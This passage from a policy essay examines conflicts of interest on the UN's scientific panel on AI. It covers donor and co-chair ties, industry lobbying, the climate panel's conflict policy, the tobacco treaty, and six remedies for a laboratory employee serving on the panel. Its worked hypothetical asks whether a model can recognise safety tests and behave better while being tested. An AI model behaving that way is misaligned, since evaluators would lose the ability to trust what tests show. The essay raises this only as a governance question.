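The organisations involved have announced several ties of this kind. Omidyar Network (2024) disclosed that it had bought just under 50,000 Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. ImpactAlpha reports a total of just under 250,000 shares, but that covers a joint purchase with two other foundations. The figures are consistent, since Omidyar's $1.5 million and the joint $7.5 million both work out at about $30 a share. Omidyar's stake was a tiny part of Anthropic, and all three foundations together took less than 1% of the FTX sale. Anthropic's value has since multiplied, so Omidyar's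 shares would now be worth far more if it has kept them.

The co-chairs also have links to donors. The Omidyar Network invested in Rappler, Maria Ressa's news site, in 2015 and gave its stake to Rappler's managers in 2018. Yoshua Bengio started LawZero, a safety non-profit, in 2025 with backers including Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

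These donations alone don't show that the donors influenced the panel's findings. Panel members are unpaid, so they don't personally receive the money. Their report is also unflattering to the laboratories. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that a small number of firms controlling AI could "undermine democratic accountability", and that methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. A critic can answer that frightening reports help the laboratories by making their products sound powerful, or by encouraging rules that smaller competitors can't afford. But if alarming and reassuring reports both count as proof of influence, no report could count against the accusation. Evidence of influence would have to come from drafts, emails or conditions attached to grants.

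The UN's acknowledgement of "conflicts" doesn't show whether it has managed them well, either. The UN asks for declarations and agrees on recusals, so it has already accepted that some members have conflicts, and its published position is that disclosure "helps to ensure" impartial advice. It could show how well it has managed them fairly easily by publishing the declarations, the recusals and the terms of each donation.

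Kahl describes two ties that involve no donor to the panel, both payments from British public funds to organisations that Bengio founded. In April 2025 the government gave notice of a £720,000 contract for Mila, the Quebec AI institute. It did not open the contract to competition because Mila could employ the writers who worked under Bengio on the International AI Safety Report. Britain's AI Security Institute later awarded LawZero up to £697,756 over 21 months under a research programme whose expert advisory board includes Bengio. Ministers said that the board has no role in choosing who gets grants. Neither sum was paid to Bengio himself.

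Kahl asks who checks how the roles fit together when each institution examines only its own decision, though he doesn't accuse Bengio of anything. The question matters for the UN AI Panel because its report covers how well governments can test models, and the British institute that does this testing also funds the co-chair's non-profit. Bengio could reasonably leave any comparison of national institutes to his colleagues.

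### What the laboratories know and what they stand to gain

The laboratories have evidence that nobody else has, because they can test a model before release, remove its safeguards, read its training records and see how millions of people use it. A panel that refused to hear from them would know much less about the newest models than their staff do.

Even critics of industry influence face this problem. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel warns against letting developers assess their own systems, then relies heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them. They are right that the panel should explain how it corrects for this reliance. But it couldn't have left the evidence out, because for many questions no other evidence was available.

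The laboratories also gain from the rules they help write. A company can ask for weak rules, which save it money, or for strict ones that it already meets but a smaller competitor doesn't. It can also influence which dangers governments discuss, as critics of the Bletchley summit complained in 2023.

On 23 September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. The Associated Press headlined its report *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all*. Companies seldom warn the world about their own products, so such testimony deserves some weight. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) reported that both companies were developing private oversight systems while calling for outside safety checks, which left open who would regulate dangerous models. An executive can be sincere about the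 danger and still prefer a remedy that leaves the company in charge. Governments should therefore take these warnings more seriously than the proposals that accompany them.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy specialists about how industry influences US regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. The interviews show what insiders worry about but don't measure how often companies succeed. The people who agree to discuss regulatory capture may also be those who already believe in it.

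Individual cases provide firmer evidence. In June 2023 *Time* published a document that OpenAI had sent to European officials the year before, in which it argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The text that the European Parliament approved that month didn't treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. Altman was publicly calling for AI regulation at the time. The law moved in the direction OpenAI had asked for, but other companies had asked for the same change, so OpenAI's own effect is uncertain.

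Companies can also affect what people say at UN events, perhaps without asking. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI for good, with caveats* (2025), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane said that the organisers of AI for Good, a summit run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), objected to one of her slides before her keynote. The slide carried the words "no AI for war crimes" and the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. She says they told her to remove it, add hundreds of other logos so that it didn't single those companies out, or not speak. This is one person's account, and the organisers may have feared a libel claim more than the loss of a sponsor, but in either case she had to change a talk that criticised the companies.

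The ITU has since given executives formal seats on its AI for Good Global Commission. Common Dreams reported that the commission was due to meet for the first time on 8 July 2026, with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda as co-chairs. Its members include Amazon's chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic. The ITU also supplies staff to the UN AI Panel's secretariat, and Salesforce's chief scientist sits on that panel. Declaring industry seats on a commission is more honest than hiding them on a scientific panel. However, the ITU now both supports the panel and hosts the companies, so it needs separate staff for the two jobs.

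Government delegates can have conflicts too. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* points out that a country can build its own data centres and still rely on Nvidia's chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models. A minister from such a country may hesitate to vote against a supplier. A declaration of personal interests would not reveal this conflict, because it is the whole state that depends on the supplier.

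### The climate panel and the tobacco treaty

The climate panel first adopted a conflict-of-interest policy covering all its authors in 2011, after an independent review by a council of the world's science academies recommended one in 2010. The policy defines a conflict as a current interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. Authors fill in a form and must update it. The policy treats strongly held opinions separately, as bias, which selectors should manage by choosing people with different views. This distinction makes sense for AI too, because a rule against strong opinions would exclude both Bengio and LeCun.

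The climate panel doesn't ban industry employees. The effectiveness of its policy came into dispute in 2026, when a Guardian investigation examined the 223 lead authors in the working group on limiting climate change. According to the National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests*, the investigation found 20 cases that raised strong concerns, or about 9% of the authors. Eleven involved links to Saudi Arabia. Two authors work for Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, and one of them, Diego Armando Moya Pinta, is writing part of the chapter on energy. The panel lists his affiliation as Imperial College London, where he has an honorary post.

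In March 2026 the panel's conflict committee reported no conflicts among the authors. The panel said nobody had referred a case to the committee because the working groups' vice-chairs had resolved every potential conflict that authors reported. Malak Al-Nory, one of the seven vice-chairs in this working group, is also a senior adviser to the Saudi energy ministry. The panel keeps the declarations and reviews confidential, citing data protection law.

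The jobs and funding reported by the National Herald are matters of fact, but nobody has shown that they changed the assessment, which isn't due for another two years. Some of the 20 cases involved environmental campaigning or sustainable finance, so the ties don't all favour the same side. The panel also argues, fairly, that large author teams and several rounds of review limit what one person can do. But its reviewers need to know about the ties to know where to look for a slant, and someone checking the energy chapter would want to know that an author worked for Aramco. The policy seems reasonable on paper, but it fails in practice because colleagues judge one another in private.

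Other bodies are more open about their experts' interests. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the WHO discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. Data protection law evidently allows a European agency to publish such declarations.

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control is much stricter. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their health policies from "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". In their 2008 guidelines, the treaty's members described the conflict between the industry and public health as fundamental and irreconcilable. They advised governments to meet the industry only when strictly necessary, to make those meetings public, and to keep its employees off delegations to the treaty's conferences.

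This rule suits tobacco because health ministries want people to stop buying the product. Very few governments want that for AI, and most want their citizens to use it more. A complete ban on contact would also deprive an AI body of evidence it needs. But tobacco's history doesn't support giving the companies seats either. Tobacco companies had internal research on the harm their products did, and governments obtained most of it through lawsuits in the 1990s, long after the companies had joined public debates about smoking. Governments had lacked the power to demand documents. An AI body with that power would have much less need for laboratory employees as members.

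### One employee and six remedies

Suppose a researcher at a frontier laboratory sits on a scientific panel and owns shares in her employer. The panel has to decide whether the laboratory's newest model can recognise safety tests and behave better during them. She helped build the model, so she probably knows more about this than anyone else on the panel.

Disclosure is the lightest remedy. An expert from a frontier laboratory declares her salary, shares and confidentiality agreement, and the panel publishes the declaration. The rules for the European Union's scientific panel on AI, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), also require experts to include relevant circumstances of close family members and to update the declaration before appointment and whenever something changes. But the expert could still write the passage about her employer's model, and readers would have to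 guess how much to discount it. Experiments suggest that they guess badly. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more from high estimates exaggerated, and they exaggerated more when the volunteers knew about the incentive. The volunteers didn't discount the advice enough, so disclosure left them worse off.

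Under a recusal rule, a panel member who works for a frontier laboratory would leave when the panel discussed her employer's model, and somebody else would draft the passage about it. It is harder to decide whether she should also leave for discussions of competitors' models. She has an interest in making them look dangerous, but if she had to leave for every frontier model she would miss much of the panel's work. A workable rule would let her answer factual questions in front of everyone, then have her leave before the members discuss their conclusions. The minutes should record that she left.

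A cap limits how many people like her can serve. The UN's rule of two members per affiliation limits each company but not industry as a whole, so 20 companies could in principle have filled all 40 seats. An overall cap of four, or 10%, would leave room for some practical knowledge and make it hard for company employees to control the panel. But it wouldn't help in this case, because she could be the only industry member and still write the important paragraph.

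With a cooling-off period, she could join the panel only after leaving the laboratory, selling her shares and waiting, say, two years. She would no longer have a salary or shares from the laboratory, but her knowledge would quickly become outdated. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the newest systems would handle tasks between 11 and 64 times as long by the time she joined. A period of six months to a year would be a better compromise for a scientific panel. An inspectorate should also have a rule for people who leave it, since an inspector who hopes to work for a laboratory next year has a reason to be lenient with it now.

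The European Union takes the simpler approach of exclusion. It bars anyone who works for, or has a contract with, a provider of AI systems from its scientific panel. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, defends a strict approach. It argues that companies have spent so heavily on think tanks and academia that officials can't "actively manage" the resulting conflicts, and that AI companies could successfully challenge decisions if the panel weren't objectively impartial. This argument is strong for the European panel, which helps to enforce a law, but weaker for the UN AI Panel, whose findings nobody can enforce or appeal against. Exclusion would also have removed at least four members of the UN AI Panel while leaving professors with company grants in place. It might have shifted the panel's conclusions too, since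 academics tend to doubt explosive progress more than laboratory researchers do.

Finally, she could sit on a separate industry council and give evidence without joining the panel. The company would submit its test results, she would answer the experts' questions, and the panel would publish the questions and answers. The panel would still get most of her knowledge, but she would have no part in its conclusion. The company would also be responsible for what she says, whereas on the panel she would supposedly speak for herself. The company could still choose which results to submit, so the panel should publish a list of what it asked for and didn't get, to make any refusal at least public.

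| Remedy | What the employee may do | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Everything, with her interests published | Readers don't know how much to discount |
| Recusal | Answer questions, then leave | Competitors' models |
| Cap | Everything, alongside few others like her | Influence over the passage she drafts |
| Cooling-off period | Join after leaving and selling her shares | Old friendships and ageing knowledge |
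| Exclusion | Nothing as a member | Academics with company money |
| Industry council | Give evidence without a say in the conclusion | The company selects the evidence |

The industry council with a public record of requests seems the best of these options for judging a named company's model. Recusal should cover the panel's remaining members, including professors whose largest grant comes from the company. An inspectorate also needs exclusion and a cooling-off period, because its findings can cost a company a lot of money. A scientific panel can be less strict on subjects where an employee's interest is remote. For example, it would be a waste to keep Tadesse out of a chapter on farming because of a job at Microsoft.

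The climate panel's record suggests that close colleagues shouldn't decide whether a member with a conflict of interest must leave the room. Bengio and Ressa, the UN AI Panel's co-chairs, help set its rules, so they may have to write a recusal rule that applies to their own organisations and donors. Tucker and colleagues recommend a standing conflict committee. Three people from outside AI, such as a retired judge or a former medicines regulator, could do the work in a few days a year, starting with the forty declarations the UN already has.
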